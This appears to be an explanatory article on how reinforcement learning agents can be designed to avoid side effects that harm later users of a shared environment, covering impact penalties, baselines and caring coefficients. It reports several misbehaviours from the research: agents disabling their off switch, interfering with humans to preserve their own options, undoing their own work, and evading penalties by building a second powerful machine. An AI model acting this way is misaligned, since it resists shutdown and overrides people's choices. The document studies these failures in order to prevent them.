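# Should a reinforcement learning agent care about the agents who act after it?

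## Agents that use the same environment one after another

A reinforcement learning agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number that its designers assign to what happens. When it finishes its task, whoever uses the same environment next has to start from the condition it left. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a kitchen that university students share. One agent cooks dinner and earns full reward for it, whatever state it leaves the kitchen in. If it puts the salt on the top shelf, a shorter cook takes longer to reach it. If it leaves the fridge open, the remaining food spoils and the next cook can't make a meal.

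The acting agent is the one that is learning or choosing now, and a subsequent agent is a person or machine that uses the kitchen afterwards. The acting agent "cares" about a subsequent agent if the subsequent agent's prospects affect the number that the acting agent maximises. The word does not imply that the acting agent has feelings.

### What the acting agent maximises

The usual model of such a situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (every arrangement the kitchen can be in), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent acts in the present one, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the kitchen got that way. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The return is the total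 reward from some moment onwards, with one more factor of γ on each later reward:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates the effect of the discount factor γ with a reward of 1 at the end of a task. At γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to finish sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the process ends at the next step.

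The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy after that. Q-learning, the algorithm behind all the experiments in *Be Considerate*, keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

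Here s′ is the state the agent reaches, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better one, which combines the reward just received with the highest estimate for any action in s′. Over many tries, a good outcome late in the task raises the estimates for the steps that led to it.

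This calculation leaves out later agents at the terminal state, where the acting agent's task ends. No action can leave a terminal state and every further reward there is zero, so its value is zero whatever condition the environment is in. In code, the update omits the term γ max Q(s′, a′) when a step ends the task, so the agent learns from r alone.

Suppose that every action in the kitchen gives a reward of −1, as in *Be Considerate*, that making a salad takes ten actions, and that shutting the fridge takes one more. With γ = 1, the agent gets a return of −10 if it leaves the fridge open and −11 if it shuts it. Both terminal states have a value of zero, so the return doesn't account for the next cook's ruined meal. The better the agent learns its task, the more reliably it leaves the fridge open.

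Making the agent more far-sighted wouldn't help, because γ is already at its maximum in this example and every reward after the terminal state is zero. Ordinary training also hides the damage. When the agent reaches a terminal state, the training program starts a new episode from a fresh initial state, so even after a thousand salads the agent has never walked into a kitchen that it left behind. A shared kitchen isn't reset this way, and food keeps spoiling after the terminal state, which is only a convention for where to stop counting one agent's rewards.

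### Side effects, and the people they fall on

The open fridge is an example of a side effect, a change to the environment that the stated objective neither rewards nor penalises. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a robot that has to move a box across a room where a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but the robot might also damage the walls or electrical sockets, and it may not be feasible to list everything it should leave alone. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives the agent no reason to preserve the rest, so the agent may disrupt it for "even a tiny advantage", such as the one step gained by leaving the fridge open.

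Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average because the current state of the environment may already reflect what people want. This is a reason to discourage change in general. But they also point out that avoiding side effects is only a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, or harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues start from this remark and count side effects as negative only if they impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents.

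The two approaches give different results when the salt shaker is moved from one shelf to another. The change is tiny by any physical measure, but whether it is a harm depends on how tall the next cook is. It also depends on what the next cook can fix. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) raises the possibility that one agent can reverse another's side effects. A cook who can't reach the salt may lose only a little time finding a chair to stand on, but can't reverse the spoiling of food.

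Bargaining, one of economists' remedies for externalities, helps to show what is missing in the kitchen. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) considers an upstream firm whose pollution costs a downstream firm a fixed amount for every unit the upstream firm makes. Suppose a unit sells for 10, making q units costs q²/2, and each unit does 4 of damage downstream. Left to itself, the upstream firm makes 10 units, earns 50 and does 40 of damage. At 6 units it would earn 42 and do 24 of damage, and the two firms together would be better off by 8. According to the Coase theorem, the firms can get there by bargaining if it is clear who holds which rights and if making a deal costs little. Both gain if the downstream firm pays the upstream firm between 8 and 16 for the cut.

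Scheid and colleagues prove a version of this for players who have to learn their own payoffs as they go. They assume that the upstream player's favorite action is not the best one for the pair. If payments are impossible and the upstream player learns to act in its own interest, the loss in total welfare grows in proportion to the number of rounds, however well the downstream player adapts. If the downstream player can pay the upstream player, it has a strategy that reduces the average loss to zero.

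The kitchen has the same one-way structure, because the first cook's reward depends only on what the first cook does. But here the cooks can't make a deal. The short cook might gladly pay for a lower shelf, but arrives after the first cook has chosen the shelf and left.

### Why reciprocity can't help

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that only the acting agent learns. They also assume that the other agents act after it has reached a terminal state and follow fixed policies, and that the designer can neither control them nor offer them incentives. A fixed policy can still respond to circumstances. For example, the next cook will behave differently in a kitchen full of spoiled food, but the cook's way of responding to each state stays the same whatever the acting agent does.

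The assumption keeps the mathematics simple, since each terminal state then has a definite value for each subsequent agent. *Be Considerate* gives a more practical reason, which is that in many real settings a machine can't compel people to cooperate consistently and rationally, or at all, so it should be able to behave decently without their help. But the assumption makes the model less realistic. Students who keep finding the fridge open will start to check it or stop buying milk, and a value function that describes their old habits will then be wrong.

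Most research on cooperation among learning agents studies agents that act at the same time and adapt to one another, rather than agents that act one after another. (The term "sequential social dilemma", common in that research, can mislead, because *Deception in Social Learning* (2021) defines it as a game in which the players move simultaneously over many time steps.) Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when purely self-interested learners end up cooperating. In their simplest game, a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b, while a player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. If the players meet only once, each does best by defecting. Some learners still settle into cooperating, which Geng and colleagues attribute to too little exploration and biased estimates.

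Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation. One way is to cooperate until the other player defects and never again afterwards, which works if γ > c/b. A more forgiving rule is to repeat the same action after a good round and switch after a bad one. This requires γ > c/(b − c) but copes better with occasional mistakes. Strangers can sustain cooperation through reputations if γq > c/b, where q is the probability that a player can see the other's record. Even players who know nothing about each other can cooperate if defection degrades an environment they must all keep using. Cooperating in both the healthy and degraded environments is stable if γ > c/(b₁ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the respective benefits of cooperation.

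All of these conditions have γ on the left, so cooperation depends on how much weight each player puts on the reward it will itself collect in later rounds. The acting agent in the kitchen has no later rounds. Its γ is effectively zero for anything beyond its terminal state, and none of the inequalities can then hold, because their right-hand sides are positive. The degraded environment comes closest to the kitchen, and it would give the agent a reason to cooperate if the same agent had to cook tomorrow with whatever it left behind today.

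Agents that are present together can learn to cooperate by adapting to each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. The agents played games of 100 rounds, half against another learner and half against a randomly drawn simple strategy, and had to work out from the play whom they were facing. They learned to adjust to their opponent within a game, which made them open to exploitation. When two agents that had learned to exploit such opponents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. The agents fell back into mutual defection if they didn't train against varied opponents, or if they were told whom they faced. So this kind of cooperation is fragile even among agents that share a game, and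 it requires that each agent be affected by how its partner responds, which isn't the case when one cook has left before the next arrives.

The 2021 preprint of *Be Considerate* also covers agents that work side by side. In this setting, an agent that carries a tool for its whole shift delays every other agent that needs it. The other agents still follow fixed policies, and any consideration for them has to come from the acting agent's own reward.

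### Whether, how and how much

If nobody can return the acting agent's help, its designer has to make its reward account for the agents who act after it. Whether the agent should care about them is therefore a question for the designer, and it involves three decisions that are easy to confuse.

One question is whether later agents should count at all. Reinforcement learning can't settle this, because it takes the reward function as given. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues throughout that designers leave something out by accident. Someone who wants the box moved also wants the robot to observe common-sense constraints on the way. This argument is persuasive, but it covers only what the designer wants. A landlord who rents out the kitchen by the hour may not want to spend an extra step on the next tenant, and then the case for shutting the fridge has to rest on the tenant's interests.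 Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues make this kind of case, contending that acting safely includes considering the wellbeing and agency of others. They take this as a premise, and their experiments, which concern how to build a considerate agent, don't test it.

If the later agents do count, the designer needs an estimate of how well each possible terminal state would serve them. *Be Considerate* (2022) represents this as a probability distribution over value functions, in effect a list of guesses about what later agents want and can do, with a probability on each guess. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a 2021 workshop version of the same work, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues say they have not tried to solve the problem of how to obtain a realistic distribution. *Be Considerate* warns that an inaccurate one can lead the agent to do harm.

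The designer still has to choose how much weight to give the estimate. *Be Considerate* rewards the acting agent both for its own task and for the return that later agents can expect, and weights the two parts with numbers called caring coefficients. Depending on these coefficients, the agent's behavior can range from ignoring everyone else to ignoring its own task reward.

The agent's estimate of later agents and the weight it gives them need separate treatment because mistakes in them can look alike from outside. A short cook may struggle to reach the salt because the acting agent gave later cooks no weight and left the shaker wherever it was standing. Or the agent may have given them a lot of weight but assumed they were as tall as itself, and so chosen the top shelf, which was considerate given the information it had. A higher caring coefficient corrects the indifference but not the mistake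 about height, and an agent that makes that mistake will then work harder to put the salt on the top shelf.

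## Theory: using the agent's own future abilities as a stand-in for others

Several proposals from 2018 onwards estimate a terminal state's value to later agents by measuring what the acting agent could still do in the environment. They use no information about the later agents. The reasoning is that a kitchen where the acting agent could still cook many different meals will probably suit other cooks too.

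Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, care about side effects because a designer may later want the same agent to do a different task in the same place. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, consider a designer who corrects a faulty reward function but finds that the agent has already broken expensive equipment. Measures of the agent's own future abilities were not originally meant to protect other agents, and using them that way relies on those agents being similar to the acting one.

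### Counting what is still within reach

The simplest measure penalises the agent for making its starting state unreachable. But making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and once the first egg is broken, the agent can never return to its starting state. It then gets no additional penalty for further damage, even for setting the kitchen on fire.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced this all-or-nothing test with an average over all states. They define the reachability of state x from state s as

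R(s; x) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from s to x and the maximum is over policies. A state one step away scores 0.99 if γ = 0.99, and an unreachable state scores 0. The penalty then compares the agent's present state s with a baseline state b, which represents how things would otherwise have been:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here |S| is the number of states, so d is the average loss of reachability. The agent receives its task reward minus β times d, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The agent now receives a larger penalty for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one, because breaking a hundred puts more states out of reach.

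A small gridworld called Box shows the difference. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest route pushes it permanently into a corner. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it. Both routes make the exact starting state unreachable, so an agent with the all-or-nothing penalty had no reason to prefer the longer one and pushed the box into the corner. An agent with relative reachability took the longer route.

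### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli generalised this from reaching states to earning rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, each of which represents a goal that the agent might have had. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get under Rᵢ after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

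R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The denominator cancels out the scale of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues usually used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. If goals were unrelated to each other, it would take an enormous number of random draws to find one that resembled "don't break things". The result suggests that damage that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to do the same to many others, and this is the best evidence for using an agent's own future abilities as a stand-in for those of others.

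Two features of the method suit later agents badly. First, the penalty uses absolute values, so the agent is penalized for any change in its abilities, including improvements. Preheating the oven for the next cook could therefore count against it. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because an agent penalized only for losses has no reason to accept being switched off, since staying on increases what it can do. In 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch when the baseline was inaction from the start, while agents penalized for all changes left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing all changes also makes the agent less able to make desirable ones.

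The other feature is that finishing the task counts as a total loss of ability, because every Qᵢ is zero at the terminal state. Reaching a goal with reward 1 then yields 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. Finishing also incurs the same penalty in a tidy kitchen as in a wrecked one, so the penalty can only discourage damage done before the last step.

### A reward for future tasks

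The future task reward of Krakovna and colleagues does distinguish between terminal states. In its basic form it adds to the task reward the quantity

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ*(s)

In each future task i, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching one goal state. F(i) is the probability of that task, and Krakovna and colleagues make every possible goal state equally likely. Vᵢ*(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal from s if it acted optimally.

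D(s) is 1 if s is terminal and 1 − γ otherwise. The value 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the current task ends at the next step and the agent has to start a new one from its current state. At a terminal state, a new task is certain to begin. With γ = 0.99, the condition of the kitchen halfway through a recipe counts a hundredth as much as its condition at the end.

For the salad-making agent with γ = 1, only the terminal state counts, and shutting the fridge costs it 1 in reward. Suppose that spoiled food would rule out a fifth of all future tasks. Leaving the fridge open then costs β/5, and the agent shuts it if β is above 5, although the designer never mentioned the fridge. Krakovna and colleagues set β as high as they could without stopping the agent from completing its current task. (Without discounting, this basic reward is a special case of the one that Alizadeh Alamdari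 and colleagues later proposed.)

### How the bonus can pay for interference

The agent now earns a bonus for everything it could still do, and other people's actions can reduce that bonus. Suppose somebody is about to eat a plate of food. Let x₀ be the state before the person eats and x₁ the state after. If the agent does nothing, the state changes irreversibly from x₀ to x₁, but if it keeps the plate out of the person's reach, the state remains x₀.

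From x₀ the agent can complete either of two future tasks. It is already at x₀, which is worth 1, and it can get to x₁ in one step by letting the person eat, which is worth γ. From x₁ it can complete only the task of being at x₁. Now ignore the agent's own task and add up the bonus over time, leaving out the first moment, which is the same either way:

- Doing nothing earns γβF(1).
- Withholding the food earns γβ( F(0) + γF(1) ).

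With γ = 0.99, β = 1 and equally likely tasks, the agent's bonus is 0.495 if it does nothing and 0.985 if it stops someone from eating their dinner, which is nearly twice as much. Doing nothing would earn the larger bonus only if the task that needs the food gone were more than a hundred times as likely as the task that needs it on the plate.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They define it relative to a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. An auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if, with no task to perform, some other policy would earn more of that reward than the baseline. This is a serious defect in any method meant to protect other people, because people use things up in ordinary life. A cook who finishes the milk reduces what the agent could do later, just as a broken fridge would, so the agent has an incentive to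 stop the cook.

### Filtering out what would have been lost anyway

Krakovna and colleagues remove the incentive by paying only for tasks that would also have been possible under the baseline policy. The calculation imagines two agents heading for the same goal. One starts from the actual state s, and the other from b, the state that the baseline policy would have produced after the same number of steps. The reward comes only when both have arrived, so the value of task i is

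Vᵢ*(s, b) = E[ γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b)) ]

In a deterministic environment, where each action has only one outcome, this is the smaller of Vᵢ*(s) and Vᵢ*(b). The agent therefore gets less reward if it leaves things worse than the baseline would have, but no extra reward for leaving them better.

In the food example, the person has eaten in the baseline state, so the task that needs the food on the plate no longer gives any reward. Withholding the food now earns 0.490, while doing nothing earns 0.495. In general, no policy can earn more than Vᵢ*(b) on any task at any step, because the smaller of two numbers can't exceed either of them. The baseline policy earns exactly Vᵢ*(b). In deterministic environments, the filtered reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

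The proof doesn't extend to environments that involve chance. Krakovna and colleagues describe a human who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose a future task needs the vase, and the actual and baseline outcomes are independent draws. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent blocks the human, the vase certainly survives in the actual room, so the probability that it survives in both rises to 0.9. The agent again has an incentive to interfere, because it gets no credit when the vase survives in the actual room but breaks in the imagined baseline.

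The fix would be to give both the same luck, so that the human knocks over the vase in both or in neither. Doing nothing and blocking would then each score 0.9. A programmer can arrange this in a simulator by reusing the random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else. They left open the stochastic case, which includes a real shared kitchen.

### The gridworld tests

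Krakovna and colleagues tested the future task reward with Q-learning agents that could move in four directions or stay put. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry human, and the agent can go straight to its goal or make a detour to take the dish off the belt. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. Box is the test described above. The Soko-coin levels contain two or three boxes and the same number of coins, and the agent can reach the coins faster by pushing the boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't finish without doing something irreversible.

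The agents estimated the bonus from ten sampled future tasks. One version computed the values exactly and another approximated them with a small neural network. The table gives the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other environments) per episode at the end of training.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
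| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent with no auxiliary reward never touched the sushi, so the auxiliary reward created the problem that the baseline policy then solved. The exact method ran out of memory on the level with three coins, where the network still left about one side effect per episode. The researchers chose these tiny worlds to expose particular failures, and the human in Sushi has no value function. The results therefore support the argument about incentives, but they don't measure whether anyone else ended up better off.

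### Which baseline?

All of these methods compare the agent's effects with a baseline. The obvious baseline is the starting state, which makes the agent resist every later change, whoever causes it. In the 2018 experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt with this baseline. In an experiment by Turner and colleagues, an agent with the same baseline blocked a pallet that was on its way to a human.

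A second option is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start, as in the future task reward. With this inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalized for what others do. But it can lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. With discounting, relative reachability produced this behavior in the 2018 tests. Naiff and Goel add in *Low-impact agency* (2023) that reversing an old change can do severe harm, since other people may have made decisions that depend on that change.

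Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, so the agent is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by reversing it. They tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, and the version with this baseline passed all five. The version that used inaction from the start as its baseline failed the vase test, and the version that used the starting state failed two tests. Relative reachability also failed two, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with the same design choices, so the experiment is stronger evidence about baselines than about which measure is better.

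Stepwise inaction can fail to penalize delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step and will break no matter what the agent does, so the agent isn't penalized when it breaks. The usual remedy is a rollout, which predicts what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, and so penalizes the agent for the breakage when it drops the vase.

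Rollouts don't help if the agent has to start something harmful that it could stop later. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post that Krakovna published under a username, gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. The agent is penalized for the consequences of an open door when it opens it, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. The open door then becomes the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. Similarly, an agent that has to open the fridge in the shared kitchen to make a salad is penalized at once for the food that would spoil, and then saves a step by leaving the fridge open.

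Another objection to the stepwise baseline is that doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a self-driving agent on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* argues that an agent with the stepwise baseline would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices, which puts it at odds with its future self.

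Vika prefers to return to the baseline of inaction from the start and prevent harmful offsetting through the task reward. If the agent earns reward for as long as the vase is safe, rather than once for moving it, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. This requires the designer to specify the task properly, which is more reasonable than requiring a list of everything to leave alone. Another option is to restart the baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Inaction from the start requires the agent to keep track of how many steps have passed, whereas stepwise inaction needs only the previous state.

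Vika's argument seems right in the kitchen case, because shutting the fridge is a desirable kind of offsetting. But researchers haven't settled on one baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction, on the grounds that the agent is then penalized only once for each action and not at all for staying idle.

Any baseline the designer picks describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws this distinction between a reference point for measuring impact and a standard for judging performance. Under an inaction baseline, an agent that walks past milk spilled by an earlier cook has had no impact, even if the floor is unpleasant for the next cook.

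### A problem to which the bonus is the solution

The early penalties were somewhat ad hoc. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, asked what problem an agent would be solving if it kept its options open. In their model, an assistant has to act before it knows its true reward function, and a human reveals the function at some later time. If the probability of this is p at every step, the assistant should meanwhile maximise

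R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*_R(s)]

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The expectations are over the reward functions that might turn out to be the true one. The first term is the reward the assistant can expect now, and the second is how well it could do from s once it knew its goal. If the possible goals are single states, all equally likely, this is approximately the future task reward.

Turner and colleagues then used the model to compare a cautious agent, which used attainable utility preservation, with an ordinary one, revealing the true goal at step 10. Over 1,000 random goals, the cautious agent did better in 78% of cases in the Box gridworld, but in only 49% in a gridworld with a pacing human. The researchers weren't sure why. In both gridworlds, the cautious agent did far better when the true goal penalised the specific side effect and lost little when that goal was reversed.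 The researchers call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science", and they didn't prove that any existing method solves their problem exactly.

Scaling up attainable utility preservation is a separate difficulty. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that the method also works in complex environments derived from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolve by simple rules. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the method's value functions with scores from outside overseers, because the original needs optimal value functions. It also adjusts the penalty's weight, λ, as harms occur, because the original has no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee on the rate of harm.

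The 2022 theorem is a good reason for the agent to preserve its own abilities if it will carry out the later task itself. But V*_R is the wrong function if someone else will do the task, unless that person can do what the agent can.

### When the agent is a good stand-in, and when it isn't

The stand-in is practical because it requires no knowledge of anyone else. An agent can learn its own abilities by acting, but it would have to be told or infer what a stranger wants and can do. The designer doesn't need to know who will use the kitchen next, or whether anyone will. The stand-in is enough for much ordinary damage, because a broken vase or spoiled food is as useless to the agent as it is to anyone else.

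An agent's own future abilities can be a poor stand-in for those of later agents when the two differ. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues built several such cases. In their kitchen tests, the stand-in worked well for the next cook when the agent and the cook had the same abilities, but not always when their abilities differed. One example is the tall agent that puts the salt on the top shelf. An agent without allergies may wipe the counter and consider it usable, although the next cook needs it disinfected. In another example, an agent that can enter every room has to put back a key that five other people may need. It has no reason of its own to avoid leaving the key in a room that only two of them can enter.

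Goals can differ too, even among agents with identical bodies. If the agents all want to play with the same doll but each comes in by a different door, an agent that considers only its own return will leave the doll by its own door. A baseline policy doesn't fix these problems, because the calculation uses the acting agent's abilities for both the actual state and the baseline state.

Distance has a similar effect. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner conceded that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect the agent's calculations. With γ = 0.99, a goal 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004 times what it would be worth to the agent now, while someone sitting next to the vase feels the loss immediately.

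Naiff and Goel call these measures "indexical" because they define impact by what the agent itself can do. They also describe a resulting loophole, in which an agent penalised for becoming more powerful can build a second machine and let that become powerful instead. The formula leaves out the second machine's abilities, just as it leaves out the short cook's. Measures that penalise only losses of ability don't have this loophole, but they still count only the acting agent's losses.

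## Theory: adding the expected return of later agents to the reward

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give the acting agent a bonus at its terminal state, but they calculate it from the value functions of the agents who come next. A short cook's value function is lower when the salt is on the top shelf, however easily the acting agent can reach it there. When action a takes the acting agent from state s to state s′, its reward is

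α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′)  if s′ is not terminal

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · W(s′)  if s′ is terminal

Here r₁ is the task reward, α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients, and W(s′) measures how well s′ would serve later agents. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary reward. Q-learning needs no change because the new term is added to the reward for the last step.

W depends on the designer's list of value functions, each with its probability P(V). The functions may belong to different agents or be alternative guesses about one agent. The acting agent doesn't need to know how many others there are or what actions they can take, since V(s′) already reflects how well another agent would do from s′. The next agent also doesn't have to start in exactly s′. For example, if a roommate usually restocks the fridge overnight, V(s′) can be an average over the states the kitchen might be in when the next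 cook arrives.

### Three ways to score a terminal state

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose three definitions of W:

- Expected return: W(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- Worst case: W(s′) = the lowest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0
- No credit for improvement: W(s′) = Σ P(V) · min( V(s′), V(s₀) ), where s₀ is the state in which the acting agent started

Suppose that every action gives a reward of −1, that α₁ = γ = 1, and that the acting agent has taken the salt from its shelf to season a dish. If the agent leaves the salt on the counter, it gets a return of −5. The next cook looks for the salt on the shelf, has to search for it, and gets −9. If the agent puts the salt back, it takes one more step and gets −6, and the next cook also gets −6. With the expected-return version, the acting agent's total is −5 − 9α₂ if it leaves the salt out and −6 − 6α₂ if it puts it back. The agent's extra step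 saves the next cook three steps, so the agent puts the salt back when α₂ exceeds 1/3.

Now suppose the next cook's value in the starting state was −7, perhaps because the salt stood behind some jars, and the acting agent would leave it at the front. In the no-credit version, a tidy kitchen then counts as −7 instead of −6, because the agent gets no credit for the improvement. Putting the salt back gains only two steps over leaving it out, so the threshold rises to 1/2.

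The expected-return and worst-case versions differ when the designer isn't sure which agent will come next. Suppose the next cook is equally likely to be one who looks for the salt on the shelf or one who works at the counter and likes to find it there.

| | Acting agent | Shelf cook | Counter cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt left out | −5 | −9 | −4 |
| Salt put back | −6 | −6 | −8 |

The next cook's expected return is −6.5 if the agent leaves the salt out and −7 if it puts the salt back. Leaving it out is also better for the agent itself, so the agent leaves it out under the expected-return version, however large α₂ is. The next cook's worst-case return is −9 with the salt out and −8 with it back, so the agent puts it back under the worst-case version once α₂ exceeds 1.

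The no-credit version can also reverse the choice. If both cooks had a value of −7 at the start, the counter cook's gain from −7 to −4 adds nothing, while the shelf cook's loss from −7 to −9 counts in full. The average is then −8 with the salt out and −7.5 with it back, and the agent puts the salt back once α₂ exceeds 2. So this version protects people from losses even when the same action would give somebody else a larger gain. It doesn't rule out every harm, because the agent may do damage and then just enough good to make up for it, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note in their 2021 preprint. For example, it could use up a cook's butter if it left the oven hot for the same cook.

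The no-credit version uses the starting state as its baseline. In earlier tests, this baseline led agents to obstruct changes that other people caused. The risk is smaller here because nobody else acts until the agent has finished. The agent would still have a reason to prevent changes that happen on their own, but only those that would make the next cook worse off, and few cooks would object to the agent preventing them.

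### Several agents, skills, and agents working side by side

A single set of value functions doesn't distinguish between one cook with uncertain habits and two cooks who will both turn up. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore also give each agent i its own coefficient αᵢ and its own list of guesses Vᵢⱼ. At the terminal state, the reward becomes

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′)

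If the shelf cook and the counter cook are both sure to come, the agent puts the salt back when three times the shelf cook's coefficient minus four times the counter cook's is greater than 1. Agent 1 in the sum is the acting agent, so its later visits to the kitchen can count too, with the same weight as its present task.

The preprint adds a variant that replaces the sum over agents with a minimum, so only the worst-off agent affects the reward. This differs from the worst-case version, which takes the minimum over guesses. Suppose only one cook is coming and is equally likely to have either set of habits. That cook is the worst-off agent, with an expected return of −6.5 if the salt stays out and −7 if it is put back, so the agent leaves it out. In the worst-case version, the returns are −9 and −8, so the agent puts it back. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for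 Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates the same reward and suggests further ways to combine the interests of several people, such as larger coefficients for those with lower expected returns.

Another version replaces value functions with skills. In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill defined by the states in which an agent can start it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. W(s′) is then the probability that the next agent can start the skill it will attempt. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe α₂ here as a budget, the most that the acting agent will give up to keep a skill available. If three quarters of the possible next cooks can start their recipe only when the salt is on the shelf, the agent spends one step putting it back once α₂ exceeds 4/3. But W(s′) doesn't measure how well the skill goes. In the table above, either cook can make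 dinner in either kitchen, so the agent has no reason to take the extra step.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also give a formula that multiplies V(s′) by 1 if the skill can start and by 0 if it can't. This backfires when returns are negative. A cook who can start and needs six steps contributes −6, while one who can't start contributes 0, so the agent does better by making the skill unavailable. The formula is safe only if the designer measures returns on a scale where starting the skill is always worth more than zero.

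For agents that work side by side, the preprint uses guesses about reward functions in place of value functions. At every step, the acting agent receives

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(rᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ(s, a, s′)

An agent that carries a tool all day now loses reward for every step that another agent spends waiting for the tool. The other agents still follow fixed policies, so the environment remains a Markov decision process for the acting agent. If the acting agent keeps collecting this reward until every agent has finished, the formula also covers agents that act one after another.

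### The future task reward as a special case

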